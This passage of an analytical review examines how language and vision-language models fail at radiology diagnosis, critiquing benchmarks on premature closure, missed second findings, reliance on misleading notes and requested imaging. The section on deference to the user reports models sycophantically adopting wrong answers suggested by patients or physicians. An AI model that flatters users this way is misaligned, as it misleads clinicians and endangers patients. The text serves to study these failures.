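Datta and colleagues had no control condition for any of these patterns, which they themselves call "observed tendencies rather than definitively established mechanisms". To show that the first idea about the hip pulled the model back, a researcher would have to change that idea, for example by starting the trace with a neutral description, and see whether the final answer changed. The chest cases have a simpler explanation, along the lines of Norman's objection to the experiments on students. Pneumonia is far more common than a malformed lung vessel, so a rational reader who was unsure about the image and had no history would often guess pneumonia too.

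The term "premature closure" is used especially loosely. In their follow-up, Datta and colleagues apply it to GPT-5's failure on a case of appendicitis, even though the model didn't stop at its first diagnosis. By their account, it reasoned at length, going back and forth between two forms of intussusception (a bowel segment sliding into the next), switching to Crohn's disease, and then returning to intussusception, without ever reaching the right answer.

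Other traces in the original paper consider more diagnoses than the final answers give. When shown a brain scan of a Dandy-Walker malformation, GPT-5 listed at least five possible diagnoses, including the correct one, but rejected it in favour of an arachnoid cyst. Having too few candidates can't explain that error. Extra reasoning also did little for GPT-5's accuracy across the benchmark. The highest effort setting took six times as long as the lowest and raised the score from 25% to 26%. One would expect a larger gain if haste were the main problem, although a long trace can still fail to consider the right things.

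The foot case is the clearest sign that a prompt can make a model seem to consider less than it does. The patient had a tarsal coalition, in which bones of the foot join abnormally, at two sites. GPT-5 identified both in its trace but named only one in its answer. Datta and colleagues think this was probably because the prompt requested a single diagnosis. A human radiologist given the same instruction would also have to choose one. Someone who saw only the final answer could easily mistake GPT-5's omission for satisfaction of search.

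Datta and colleagues did not run the same scan with a request for all abnormalities, which would have tested this directly. They also excluded cases with a broad differential when they built the benchmark. Its scores therefore measure how often a model's one answer is right, not how many diagnoses it can produce.

Models generally give more diagnoses when researchers ask for them. *Diagnostic performances of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, and Gemini 1.5 Pro*, a text-only test from 2024, used 324 quiz questions from a radiology journal. Every answer contained three diagnoses, apart from six refusals by Gemini. Counting all three raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 41.0% to 49.4%, so a single-answer score would have missed only a few correct diagnoses. The true disease was still missing from about half of its lists.

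The equivalent evidence with images is hard to use. *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 138 textbook images, each with a short history. The models had to give the best diagnosis and a brief differential. ChatGPT named the correct disease in 80.4% of cases but listed only 7.0% of the textbook's alternative diagnoses. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 72.5% and 36.4%.

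The scoring may partly explain why this resembles the pattern that Rao and colleagues found. The differential scores counted only terms that matched the textbook's wording, whereas the scoring of the main diagnosis allowed for synonyms. A brief list also can't cover a long one. The ChatGPT figure is doubtful too, because the paper also gives 1.1% for what it defines as the same quantity.

### Missing the second finding

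The radiology experiments on satisfaction of search, which Berbaum and colleagues began in 1990, compare what readers report on films with and without an added abnormality. Readers who miss the original abnormality have not necessarily stopped looking. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) summarises eye-tracking work in which readers had often looked straight at the abnormality they failed to report. Adamo and colleagues' review includes explanations other than early stopping, and this finding is one reason to take them seriously.

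Inattentional blindness is a related effect in which people busy with one task fail to notice something plainly visible, even before they have found anything. In the best-known medical example, 83% of radiologists searching a chest CT for nodules did not report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into the scan.

Shin looked for a counterpart in AI models. The text-only part of the study used 64 radiology scenarios, each with a lung nodule and an unrelated emergency such as a tension pneumothorax (a collapsed lung that is compressing the heart). Each model received every scenario with three different instructions: to report all significant findings, to work up the nodule in detail, and to report only the nodule. Two language models judged whether the answers mentioned the emergency.

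| Model | Reported the emergency when asked for a work-up of the nodule |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 |

With the open instruction all four reported it nearly every time. With the order to report nothing else, none of them ever did.

For the multimodal part, Shin pasted a yellow star or a faint disc onto 12 chest images and asked the same models either to count the pairs of ribs or to describe everything they saw. When counting ribs, the two GPT models never mentioned either object, while Haiku and Sonnet mentioned the star about half the time. When asked to describe everything, the models reported the star in 79% to 96% of cases. A later check found that two of the 12 images were duplicates and two weren't X-rays, but removing them did not change the direction of any comparison.

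Shin counts an omission only if the same model reported the object under the open instruction, which excludes objects the model can't recognise. But when answers vary from run to run, this selection can produce a gap by chance. A model that mentions the disc two times in three, whatever the instruction, would show a gap of a third on the selected items. Chance might explain part of the smaller gaps, but it can't explain a model that goes from nearly always reporting the star to never reporting it.

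One objection is that the models were following instructions. Shin replies that the radiologists also missed the gorilla because of an instruction. This is only partly convincing, because the radiologists were told what to look for but were free to mention a gorilla. A radiologist told to report only the nodule would also leave out the pneumothorax, and that would not be blindness. The work-up request is the better test because it forbids nothing, and a physician who read such a scenario would surely mention the emergency.

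Shin describes an effect on what the models report and does not claim that they have a human-like limit on attention. In a further test on 24 scenarios, a separate critic with an open-ended instruction recovered every omitted finding. The effect varied widely among the seven models in the full study, and one flagship model continued to report safety-critical findings under narrow instructions. An omitted pneumothorax is equally dangerous to the patient whether the model failed to register it or registered it but left it out. But the study is indirect evidence about satisfaction of search, because it varies the task and not whether a first abnormality is present.

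### Two diseases in one patient

*CLIMB* (Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether models miss a second diagnosis, though only in text. Its synthetic patients have one to four conditions. A model playing the doctor receives the patient's age, sex and opening complaints, along with a list of candidate diseases. It can ask up to twenty questions before listing every condition it diagnoses. The prompt includes an explanation that diseases can coexist and an instruction to keep investigating after finding one.

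In one experiment, Kesmen and colleagues created simulated patients with two equally severe diseases. GPT-5.6 interviewed each patient twice, starting once with findings from one disease and once with findings from the other. It identified the disease presented first about twice as often as the other. Each disease was presented first in one of the interviews, so the difference can't be due to one being easier to recognise. Some difference is reasonable, however, because the model is given the first disease's findings at the start and has to ask for the rest.

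GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of consultations when two of the opening symptoms fitted both diseases, up from 37% when those two fitted only the first. It named both diseases in only 32%, up from 27%. Kesmen and colleagues describe the model as following a single hypothesis and considering another mainly when a finding it has already seen points to one.

Stopping too soon explains little of the models' failure to find every diagnosis. When the researchers made GPT-5.6 continue past the point where it would have stopped, after twenty questions it had found an average of only 1.3 correct diagnoses in patients with two conditions and 1.9 in patients with four. The extra questions mostly added wrong diagnoses.

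Giving GPT-5.6 the full record from the start didn't solve the problem either. It named exactly the right set of conditions for 10% of patients with two conditions, compared with 6% when it had to ask for information. A simple statistical classifier recovered 79% to 99% of the sets from the same records, so the records contained enough information, at least for a program fitted to this kind of data. Kesmen and colleagues ran all the models with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and GPT-5.6 might do better with more reasoning.

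The results also help answer the question left open by the foot scan. Here the prompt asked for every diagnosis, and in another condition Kesmen and colleagues even told the models how many there were, but the models still left some out. At least in text, then, being asked for a single answer can't be the only reason models miss diagnoses. When patients had only one disease, the models often named it and then added wrong ones, so they weren't simply listing too few diagnoses.

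These tests resemble the radiology experiments to different degrees:

| Test | What the researchers changed | What they kept the same | Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction of search in radiologists | Whether an added abnormality was present | Instruction and original abnormality | Images |
| Shin | Instruction | Scenario or image | Text and images |
| Kesmen and colleagues, paired openings | Which disease's findings came first | Patient and instruction | Text |
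| Datta and colleagues, foot scan | Nothing | | Images |

The paired openings are a good test of anchoring on early findings. But both diseases are always present, so this test can't show whether the presence of the first disease makes the model more likely to miss the second. Comparing patients who have one condition with patients who have two comes closer to showing this, as long as the comparison accounts for two diagnoses being harder to get right than one.

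With the full record, GPT-5.6 named the exact set of conditions for 30% of patients with one condition, 10% with two and 4% with three. An independent 30% chance of identifying each condition would give 9% for two and 3% for three, so interference between diseases isn't needed to explain its decline. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 76% with one condition to 23% with two, whereas independent chances would give 58%. The calculation is rough because an extra wrong diagnosis also makes a set incorrect, but Gemini's gap is large enough to suggest that a second disease makes the first harder for it to identify. To test a VLM for the same effect, researchers could show it chest X-rays containing a nodule, with and without an added opacity, ask for all abnormalities each time, and compare how often it reports the nodule.

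## Whether the image or the accompanying text decides the answer

Adding an opacity to an X-ray is a useful test only if the model's answer depends on the X-ray. In an extreme form of early commitment, a VLM can base its answer almost entirely on the text. Accuracy alone doesn't reveal this, because a model that answers "yes" whenever someone asks about a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) will score well on any set of X-rays in which most patients have one.

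### Changing the X-ray and keeping the question

Researchers looked for this problem directly in a causal audit of chest X-ray models, which they released in June 2026 and later revised. In the revised version, they put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about X-rays to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Five were VLMs, two received only text, and one was a classifier that received only the image. They kept each question the same, altered the X-ray, and counted how many of each model's correct answers changed.

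| Change to the X-ray | Metric | Model that ignores the image | Perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the region a radiologist marked as the evidence | Causal grounding rate: share of correct answers that change | 0% | Up to 100% |
| Hide an equal region elsewhere | Irrelevant-mask stability: share that stay the same | 100% | 100% |
| Swap in another patient's X-ray with the same label | Unrelated-image answer rate: share that stay the same | 100% | 100% |
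| Swap in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label | Opposite-label flip rate: share that change | 0% | 100% |

The same-label swap can't distinguish a model that reads images perfectly from one that ignores them, because even a radiologist would answer "yes" again when shown a different patient's effusion. In the first version of the audit, the systems that used the image kept 75% to 82% of their correct answers after this swap, which may not indicate a problem. The revised version relies mainly on the opposite-label swap.

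One VLM, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" to every X-ray. Another, Mistral Small 4, changed its answers without following the label. The other three VLMs and the image classifier did respond to the image, but after the opposite-label swap they repeated about half of the answers that had been correct before it. Poor X-ray reading could explain this even if the question hadn't settled the answer. On a balanced set of cases, these systems answered "yes" for 40% to 49% of the X-rays that lacked the finding, and a system with that many false positives will often repeat its "yes" after the finding disappears.

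Hiding the marked region of the image gives equally ambiguous results. On the balanced set, which radiologists also read, hiding it changed 21% to 28% of the correct answers from the three VLMs that used the image, compared with 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and only 13% of another's. Evidence often remains outside the marked box, so a low rate of changed answers (the causal grounding rate) doesn't show that a reader ignored the image.

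In the audit's first version, a medical language model that never received an image scored within 5.7 points of the best multimodal system and slightly ahead of a radiologist on 80 cases. The revised version explains that the comparison with the radiologist used only X-rays that contained the finding, so "yes" was always correct, and LLaVA-Med scored 100%. On the balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The text-only model answered "yes" to 176 of the 200.

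On the questions that required the image, the best multimodal system beat the text-only model by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to cases with and without the finding. The gap on the full set was small mostly because the VLMs read X-rays poorly. The text-only model scored 55.3% on the revised set, where random guessing would score 50%, but it still beat two of the VLMs.

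### Adding a misleading note

The audit's questions contained little that could compete with the image. In a hospital, a VLM would usually also receive a request form, an earlier report or a colleague's draft, any of which could be wrong. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests what VLMs do when this material conflicts with the X-ray.

For each of 240 X-rays, a radiologist confirmed the correct finding and chose a plausible wrong one. The researchers then added five kinds of context, each in a reliable and a misleading version. Three were text: the clinical indication (the reason for the examination), the report on an earlier X-ray, and a preliminary note on the current one. The other two were the earlier X-ray itself and an arrow on the current X-ray. The radiologist made the misleading texts by rewriting the originals to suggest the wrong finding, without changing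 the other clinical details. The misleading earlier X-ray came from a different patient who had the wrong finding, and the misleading arrow pointed away from the abnormality.

Ten VLMs chose one of 12 labels for each X-ray, first from the image alone and then with each kind of context. Lee and colleagues used two metrics:

Switch-to-wrong rate = cases that were correct from the image alone but wrong with the context ÷ all cases that were correct from the image alone

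Context-aligned error rate = switched cases in which the new answer is the suggested label ÷ all switched cases

GPT-5.5, for example, identified 73 of the 240 findings from the image alone. In a later run with misleading preliminary notes, it got 56 of those 73 wrong, a switch-to-wrong rate of 76.7%.

The table gives averages across the ten models. The difference column, which is the misleading rate minus the reliable rate, is not in the paper.

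| Context | Switched, reliable version | Switched, misleading version | Difference (points) | Misleading switches that landed on the suggested label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 14.3 | 64.2% |
| Earlier report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 32.8 | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 64.8 | 85.3% |
| Earlier X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 6.5 | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 19.3 | 16.5% |

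Across all models, 74.6% of the answer switches caused by misleading text were to the suggested label, compared with 17.6% of those caused by misleading images. Every model showed the same pattern.

### Luck, instability and anchoring

It is tempting to call this anchoring, but part of the switching has nothing to do with the content of the note.

Some of the initially correct answers were lucky guesses. With 12 options, a guess is right 8% of the time, and the models' accuracy from the image alone ranged from 8% to 36%. Llama 3.2 got 20 cases right, as many as guessing would give on average. GPT-5.5 scored 30%. If it recognised the finding in some cases and guessed evenly among the 12 options in the rest, it recognised the finding in about 24% of cases, and about a fifth of its correct answers were lucky. Almost any change to the prompt could change a lucky answer, and a new guess would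 be wrong 11 times out of 12.

Luck inflates the switch rates, but it doesn't explain why text and images differ in which answers the models switch to. When Lee and colleagues kept only the models that scored at least 20% from the image alone, the difference fell only from 57.0 points to 55.9.

The switching rate under reliable context is the baseline for measuring the effect of misleading context. A misleading earlier X-ray produced a switching rate of 35.7%, only 6.5 points higher than the patient's own earlier X-ray, so most of that switching can't be attributed to the X-ray being misleading. The baseline is imperfect because the reliable indications and earlier reports were genuine hospital documents. A patient's last report may describe a disease that has since cleared up, and a model that switched because of it was responding to real information. The evidence that models followed misleading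 context is clearest for preliminary notes. Misleading notes caused 65 points more switching than reliable ones, and 85% of the switched answers matched the label the note suggested.

The models may have ignored the suggestions in misleading images because they couldn't interpret them, so the low figures for these images don't show that the models resist visual suggestions. If switched answers were spread evenly over the 11 wrong labels, 9% would land on the suggested one by chance. Unlike a note that names the wrong finding, an arrow doesn't identify any finding. The earlier X-ray can pull a model towards the wrong finding only if the model recognises that finding in it, and these models averaged 24% at recognising a finding in a single X-ray. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how recognisable the wrong finding was in the misleading images.

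Anchoring means relying too heavily on information that came first, but in this prompt the text came after the X-ray. The image-only answer came from a separate run, so the model was not abandoning an earlier answer when it read the text. To test for anchoring, researchers would have to present the same note before the X-ray in one condition and after it in another, which MC-CXR did not do. If the note had more influence when it came first, its position would explain part of its effect.

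### What an ideal observer would do

Anchoring also requires that the model give the note more weight than it deserves. Norman's objection to the experiments on students applies here too, because the model isn't told that the note is false. How much weight the note deserves depends on how well the model reads X-rays.

Suppose the model's own reading is right 30% of the time, roughly GPT-5.5's score, and it treats notes as 90% accurate. Suppose also that the 12 findings are equally common, and that the two sources err independently, each with its errors spread evenly over the 11 wrong labels. The model reads the X-ray as showing oedema (fluid in the lungs), and the note gives pneumonia.

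If pneumonia is correct, the model has misread the image and the note is right: (0.70 ÷ 11) × 0.90 = 0.0573

If oedema is correct, the model is right and the note is wrong: 0.30 × (0.10 ÷ 11) = 0.0027

On this evidence, pneumonia is about 21 times as likely as oedema. After allowing for the ten other findings, pneumonia has a probability of 87% and oedema 4%. An ideal observer in the model's position would switch to the note's label, and MC-CXR would count the switch as a failure.

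The number of labels cancels out, so the ratio is the odds that the note is right divided by the odds that the reading is right: (0.90 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 21. Ninety per cent is too high for MC-CXR, where each X-ray comes with one good note and one bad one. But even if notes are assumed to be right only 50% of the time, the model should favour the note by 2.3 to 1, because its own reading is right only 30% of the time.

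Relying on the text also helps when the text is good. With reliable preliminary notes, average accuracy rose from 24% to 66%. The radiologist in Lee and colleagues' study had derived those notes from the report on the current X-ray, so they contained the answer, but a model that ignored all notes would not have benefited. An ordinary clinical history is also a legitimate guide to what an X-ray will show. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2026) used discharge summaries written before each X-ray to estimate the pre-test probability of each finding.

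A weakness of this defence of the models is that it uses one average accuracy for every X-ray, when some findings are much easier to recognise than others. If the model is 95% sure that it sees a large pneumothorax, the odds are 19 to 1 for its reading and 9 to 1 for the note, so it should keep its own answer, which is about twice as likely to be right as the note's. An ideal observer would therefore give up its doubtful readings and keep its clearest ones. The models in MC-CXR replied with a single letter, so the results don't show whether they did this.

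Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, measured the strength of the evidence for each example, though with documents and everyday photographs instead of medical images. They gave four small open VLMs a question along with a passage and an image that supported different answers. They then made the passage less reliable by replacing words at random, and the image less reliable by blurring it. By also asking the question with only the passage, only the image, or neither, they could estimate how far each source moved the model by itself. They used these estimates to predict its choice when it had both:

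Preference for the passage's answer = (text weight × text evidence) + (image weight × image evidence) + prior preference

All of these quantities except the weights are log-odds. Both weights would be 1 if a model used each source as fully when it had both as when it had only one. Barua and colleagues fitted the weights on examples with at most one degraded source, then tested them on new examples with both degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation in preferences for three of the models and 69% for Gemma 3. A rule of following whichever source was more convincing explained 45% to 61%, and fixing both weights at 1 explained 48% to 72%. The models therefore combined the two sources, but not with the ideal weights of 1.

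Their main conclusion is that what other researchers have called "blind faith in text" is largely a response to stronger evidence in the text. The oedema example shows how this can happen. The note favours pneumonia over oedema by 99 to 1, or 4.6 in natural log-odds, and the model's reading of the image favours oedema by 4.7 to 1, or 1.55. A model that gave the text only half the weight it deserved would still favour pneumonia by 2.3 − 1.55 = 0.75, or about 2 to 1, and so would follow the note.

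Another non-medical experiment found a real bias towards text. In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), six VLMs estimated the position of a marker on a ruler from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. For numerical estimates like this, there is a standard formula for the ideal weights, which *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) also uses to study text and images:

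Text weight = (1 ÷ variance of text errors) ÷ (1 ÷ variance of text errors + 1 ÷ variance of image errors)

If the sentence typically has half the error of the picture, it should get 80% of the weight. All six models relied more on the picture when the formula gave it more weight, but most didn't adjust nearly enough. Between 39% and 78% of their answers copied the midpoint of the range given in the sentence. Copying is hard to defend as a way of combining evidence, because even a blurry picture should change the estimate a little.

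These experiments are consistent with both explanations. Models are often right to favor the text because they read images poorly, but some also give the text too much weight. The high switch rates in MC-CXR don't show how much each explanation contributes, because they don't account for the strength of the evidence in each case.

### Text from another patient

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the influence of the image from that of the text, because it measured how well each model did with each source alone. Eight VLMs classified 1,000 chest X-rays, half normal and half abnormal. The researchers then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite label. They still scored the answers against the original label, so a high score after an image swap means that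 the model followed the text.

The last column shows the expected scores of a hypothetical model that is right 83% of the time from text and never uses the image.

| Input | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Model that ignores the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray with its own text | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Text only | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| X-ray only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Original X-ray, opposite text | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
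| Original text, opposite X-ray | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Both models' scores, 0.67 and 0.68, show that they could read the X-rays to some extent. Yet once they had text, they behaved almost exactly as if the image weren't there. Weaker models followed the text too. Across all eight models, swapping the text overturned 31% to 66% of initially correct answers, while swapping the image overturned 2% to 16%. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, had already found a marked dependence on text in six open models, with eye scans as well as chest X-rays.

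Even an ideal observer could produce the most alarming-looking result, the fall from 0.83 to 0.18. For GPT-5, the odds that the text is right are 0.83 to 0.17 and the odds that its reading of the image is right are 0.67 to 0.33, so when the two disagree, the odds favor the text by 2.4 to 1. An observer that knew only these averages would always side with the text, and would score 0.17 after a swap.

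The results in the first two rows of the table are harder to justify, because adding the correct X-ray to the text didn't improve the accuracy of GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. The text must be vague and the X-ray clear in some cases, and a model that weighed the evidence case by case should do better on those when it has the X-ray. This suggests that both models underused the image, although the gain could also be small if the X-rays that are easy to read mostly come with clear text.

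The labels also favour the text. Software extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and Restrepo and colleagues describe the accompanying text sometimes as clinical history and sometimes as the report itself. If it was the report, the models were given the source of the labels, and following the text was the best way to score well.

In *Why Text Prevails*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models a written description of the findings on each chest X-ray, with and without the X-ray itself. Adding the image often lowered accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 46% with the description alone to 41% with both. An ideal observer would not lose accuracy on average from an extra image, because it could ignore the image. But the test used only 200 X-rays, so GPT-4o's drop amounts to ten cases, and on a set of brain scans the images raised its accuracy from 80% to 83%.

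Irrelevant text makes a cleaner test because it should not change the model's answer. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of older examinations, such as a knee X-ray or a wrist ultrasound, to the record. With all five, GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 0.86 to 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.86 to 0.85. Accuracy fell further for smaller models, from 0.79 to 0.66 for LLaVA 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.71 for MedGemma 1.5. One of the five reports was relevant because it described an earlier chest X-ray that contradicted the current one, so some change in the answers was reasonable.

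The two stronger models followed text about the chest but ignored text about a knee, so they were not following text indiscriminately. This fits the view that they rely on text because it is informative, though getting nothing out of the X-ray is still a failure.

### Deference to the user

The misleading text can also come from the person asking the question. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 VLMs on 2,122 multiple-choice questions about medical images, adding a remark in which a patient, medical student or physician suggested a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of answers that match the wrong suggestion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of the proprietary models, at 46%, compared with 59% for GPT-4.1. Several medical models exceeded 95%. All of these models are now old.

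The sycophancy rate includes every question, so it counts a wrong answer as sycophantic even if the model would have chosen it without any suggestion. MC-CXR avoids this flaw. Yuan and colleagues also report how often the suggestion changed the answer, which was 37% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 51% for GPT-4.1, so the suggestions caused most of the effect. But its size is partly due to the researchers keeping only remarks that had worked in preliminary trials, so the rates don't show how models respond to typical remarks from users.

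*EchoBench* offers a rough check on the ideal observer's defence, because its suggestions come from sources of different reliability. An ideal observer would trust an experienced physician more than something a patient had read online. GPT-4.1 adopted the wrong answer 63% of the time when a patient cited online information and 50% when a physician cited years of experience. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two rates were almost equal (41% and 42%). The remarks also differed in wording, so this isn't a controlled comparison of sources, but there is no sign that either model gave more weight to the more reliable source.

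### Reporting the conflict

Even when the model is right to favour the note, it should report that the X-ray suggested a different diagnosis. In the oedema example, pneumonia has a probability of 87% after the model weighs both sources, which leaves a 13% chance that the note is wrong. If one of the alternatives is a pneumothorax, that chance is enough reason for someone to look at the film again.

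A silent switch can also make the physician count the same evidence twice. Suppose the physician has already read the note, which alone favours pneumonia over oedema by 99 to 1, and asks the VLM for an independent reading of the X-ray. If the model answers "pneumonia", the physician may treat this as new evidence and multiply the odds by 4.7, which gives about 470 to 1. But the model's actual reading of the X-ray was oedema, so the physician should have divided the odds by 4.7, which gives about 21 to 1.

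One solution is to ask the model both what the X-ray shows by itself and what the patient most likely has given all the information. The note may legitimately change the second answer but should not affect the first. If it changes the first, the model has made an error, regardless of how reliable notes are. In MC-CXR, the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not report a disagreement between the image and the note or decline to answer. Lee and colleagues also ran the proprietary models with minimal reasoning.

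In a small follow-up, Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 different instructions for the 73 cases that it had originally got right:

| Instruction | Switched with a misleading earlier report | Switched with a misleading preliminary note |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.8% | 76.7% |
| Treat the current image as the primary evidence | 57.5% | 75.3% |
| Prefer the image if the context disagrees with it | 37.0% | 41.1% |

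Telling the model that the image came first made no clear difference. Restrepo and colleagues tried a similar instruction, also without meaningful effect. The instruction about disagreement worked much better, perhaps because it specified what to do in exactly this situation. But the model's judgement may not have improved. A reader that is right 30% of the time and always overrules the note will do worse than one that follows it, unless most of the notes are bad. Lee and colleagues did not rerun the reliable notes, so the follow-up doesn't show how many correct answers the model would have lost with the new instruction.

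Models can learn to spot a conflict between image and text, which is easier than resolving one. *CLASH* (2025), a benchmark of everyday photographs with contradictory descriptions, found that models varied widely in how well they noticed the contradictions, and that further training on the task produced large gains. In radiology, *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a language model trained to compare a report with evidence taken from the image. On a test set of 524 items, half of them inconsistent, it flagged 97.7% of the inconsistent items and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the others. The model only had to flag that the report and the image disagreed, not decide which was right.

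## Which tests the models request and when they stop

A model that detects a conflict between a report and an X-ray still needs the finding that would resolve it. In most of the image experiments so far, the model couldn't request that finding because the researchers had already chosen what it would see. In sequential diagnosis tests, the model starts with little information and must request the rest, so the transcript shows what it requested and when it stopped.

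### Brain scans on request

*DDx-TRACE* (2026) applies this format to VLMs, using 211 published teaching cases in neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and spine. The researchers scored 191 of them and left out 20 whose contradictions even senior physicians could not resolve. (Another multimodal test, *MTBBench* (2025), lets models choose which of a cancer patient's files to open, but it asks multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, not for a differential diagnosis that changes as evidence arrives.)

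At the start of each case, the model receives the patient's history and the number of hidden imaging studies, but not a description of them. A study is a figure or group of figures from the published case, such as one type of MRI scan, and a typical case has four. On every turn, the model lists four possible diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. It then either requests one study in its own words or stops and says where the abnormality is. A matching program, which is not a language model, compares the request with the hidden studies. The model receives images only if the program finds a match, but every request counts towards a limit of six.

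Requests carry no other penalty, so under the threshold rule a model should keep requesting studies as long as any of them might change its answer. But the prompt also includes instructions not to request imaging just to use up the limit and to stop once the evidence is sufficient, so some of the models' restraint comes from following these instructions.

To judge whether a model stopped too soon, the researchers needed to know which studies it should have seen. At least two physicians per case labelled each study essential, optional or unnecessary, and senior physicians settled the disagreements. This gives a measure of how much of the essential evidence a model obtained:

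Essential-evidence recall = essential studies the model obtained ÷ all essential studies in the case

A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored each diagnosis from 0 to 3, and the researchers divided the score by 3. A model reaches a clinically supported diagnosis if, on some turn, its leading diagnosis scores at least 2/3 and its essential-evidence recall is 1. For example, if a case has three essential studies and the model names the right disease after seeing two of them, its recall is 0.67, so the diagnosis is correct but unsupported.

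One example is a case of caudal regression syndrome, a birth defect in which the lower part of the spine does not form fully. GPT-5.4 Mini started from the history and made a request that matched none of the hidden studies, so that request returned no images. It then stopped without ever obtaining the MRI scans that the physicians considered relevant, and named caudal regression syndrome. The diagnosis earned full marks, so a test that scored only the final answer would not show that the scans were missing.

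A patient's history can sometimes be enough to identify the diagnosis. Five models given the history but no images had an average diagnosis score of 0.26, two thirds of the 0.39 they averaged when they could request studies. The cases are also online, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Either could explain a right answer without the scans, but skipping them would still be unsafe in a real patient, whose history might fit several diseases.

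### What 13 models did

The researchers tested 13 VLMs. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Requests per case | Requests that matched nothing | Essential-evidence recall | Diagnosis score | Supported diagnosis reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 23% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 30.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 14% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 25.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.4 | 23% | 0.71 | 0.42 | 16.3% |
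| GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | 27% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.8 | 23% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.5 | 10% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 3.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7 | 54% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 2.6% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 1.4 | 29% | 0.26 | 0.08 | 1.0% |

GPT-5.4 Mini is the clearest candidate for premature closure. It made 1.5 of a possible six requests per case and obtained less than half of the essential evidence. MedGemma 27B's diagnosis score was half as high as GPT-5.4 Mini's, but it did not close prematurely. It made more requests than any other model and, although over half of them matched nothing, obtained more of the essential evidence than GPT-5.4 Mini did.

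(An unmatched request isn't necessarily a bad one. The model may have asked for a sensible scan that the published case happened not to include.)

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a supported diagnosis in only 30.9% of cases. To meet this criterion, a model must both obtain the essential studies and make the correct diagnosis. Gemini 3 Flash obtained roughly 77% of essential studies and diagnosed roughly 54% of cases correctly. If each case had two essential studies and all these outcomes were independent, a model with those rates would meet the criterion in 0.77 × 0.77 × 0.54, or 32%, of cases. Gemini 3 Flash's result could therefore occur without any special tendency to stop at the wrong moment.

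The researchers report no results for physicians on the same test to compare with the 30.9%. Physicians might not score very high, since those who labelled the studies agreed on a study's importance 75% of the time (kappa 0.36). At that rate, two of them would label all four studies in a typical case the same way only about a third of the time. A radiologist who followed their own judgement could easily skip a scan that the final labels call essential.

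Gemini 3 Flash was both the judge and the model with the most supported diagnoses, so it may have favoured its own answers. GPT-5.4's ratings of whether an answer was acceptable matched Gemini's 94% of the time, so favouritism probably isn't distorting the results much. Agreement with a human scorer was lower, at 74%.

The probabilities tell more about closure than the final answer does. The researchers add up the probability that a model gives to the correct diagnosis and to acceptable alternatives, and subtract the probability that it gives to everything else. Since the four probabilities sum to 1, this works out as:

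Confidence alignment = 1 − 2 × (probability given to unacceptable diagnoses)

The 13 models averaged −0.05 on their last turn, meaning they put just over half of their probability on diagnoses that were neither correct nor reasonable alternatives. That share was 23% for Gemini 3 Flash and 82% for MedGemma 1.5 4B. The format exaggerates this somewhat, because a model can't reserve any probability for "something else". The researchers also report a much higher value, 0.29, which they describe as the average of this measure over all turns. This value probably reflects a different quantity, because in conditions where models answered only once, it is almost identical to the diagnosis score, which the published formula would not produce. The gap between 0.29 and −0.05 therefore doesn't show that the models' beliefs got worse as evidence came in.

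### Failing to ask or failing to read

A model may miss a diagnosis because it lacked the right scan or because it misread the scan. To separate these causes, the researchers ran five of the models under other conditions. In one, the model received every image at once. In another, it received every study in turn, in the physicians' preferred order, and updated its list of possible diagnoses after each. In a third, it requested studies as usual, but each came with an expert's written findings.

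| Model | History only | Requests its own studies | All images at once | All studies in preferred order | Requests its own, with findings in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
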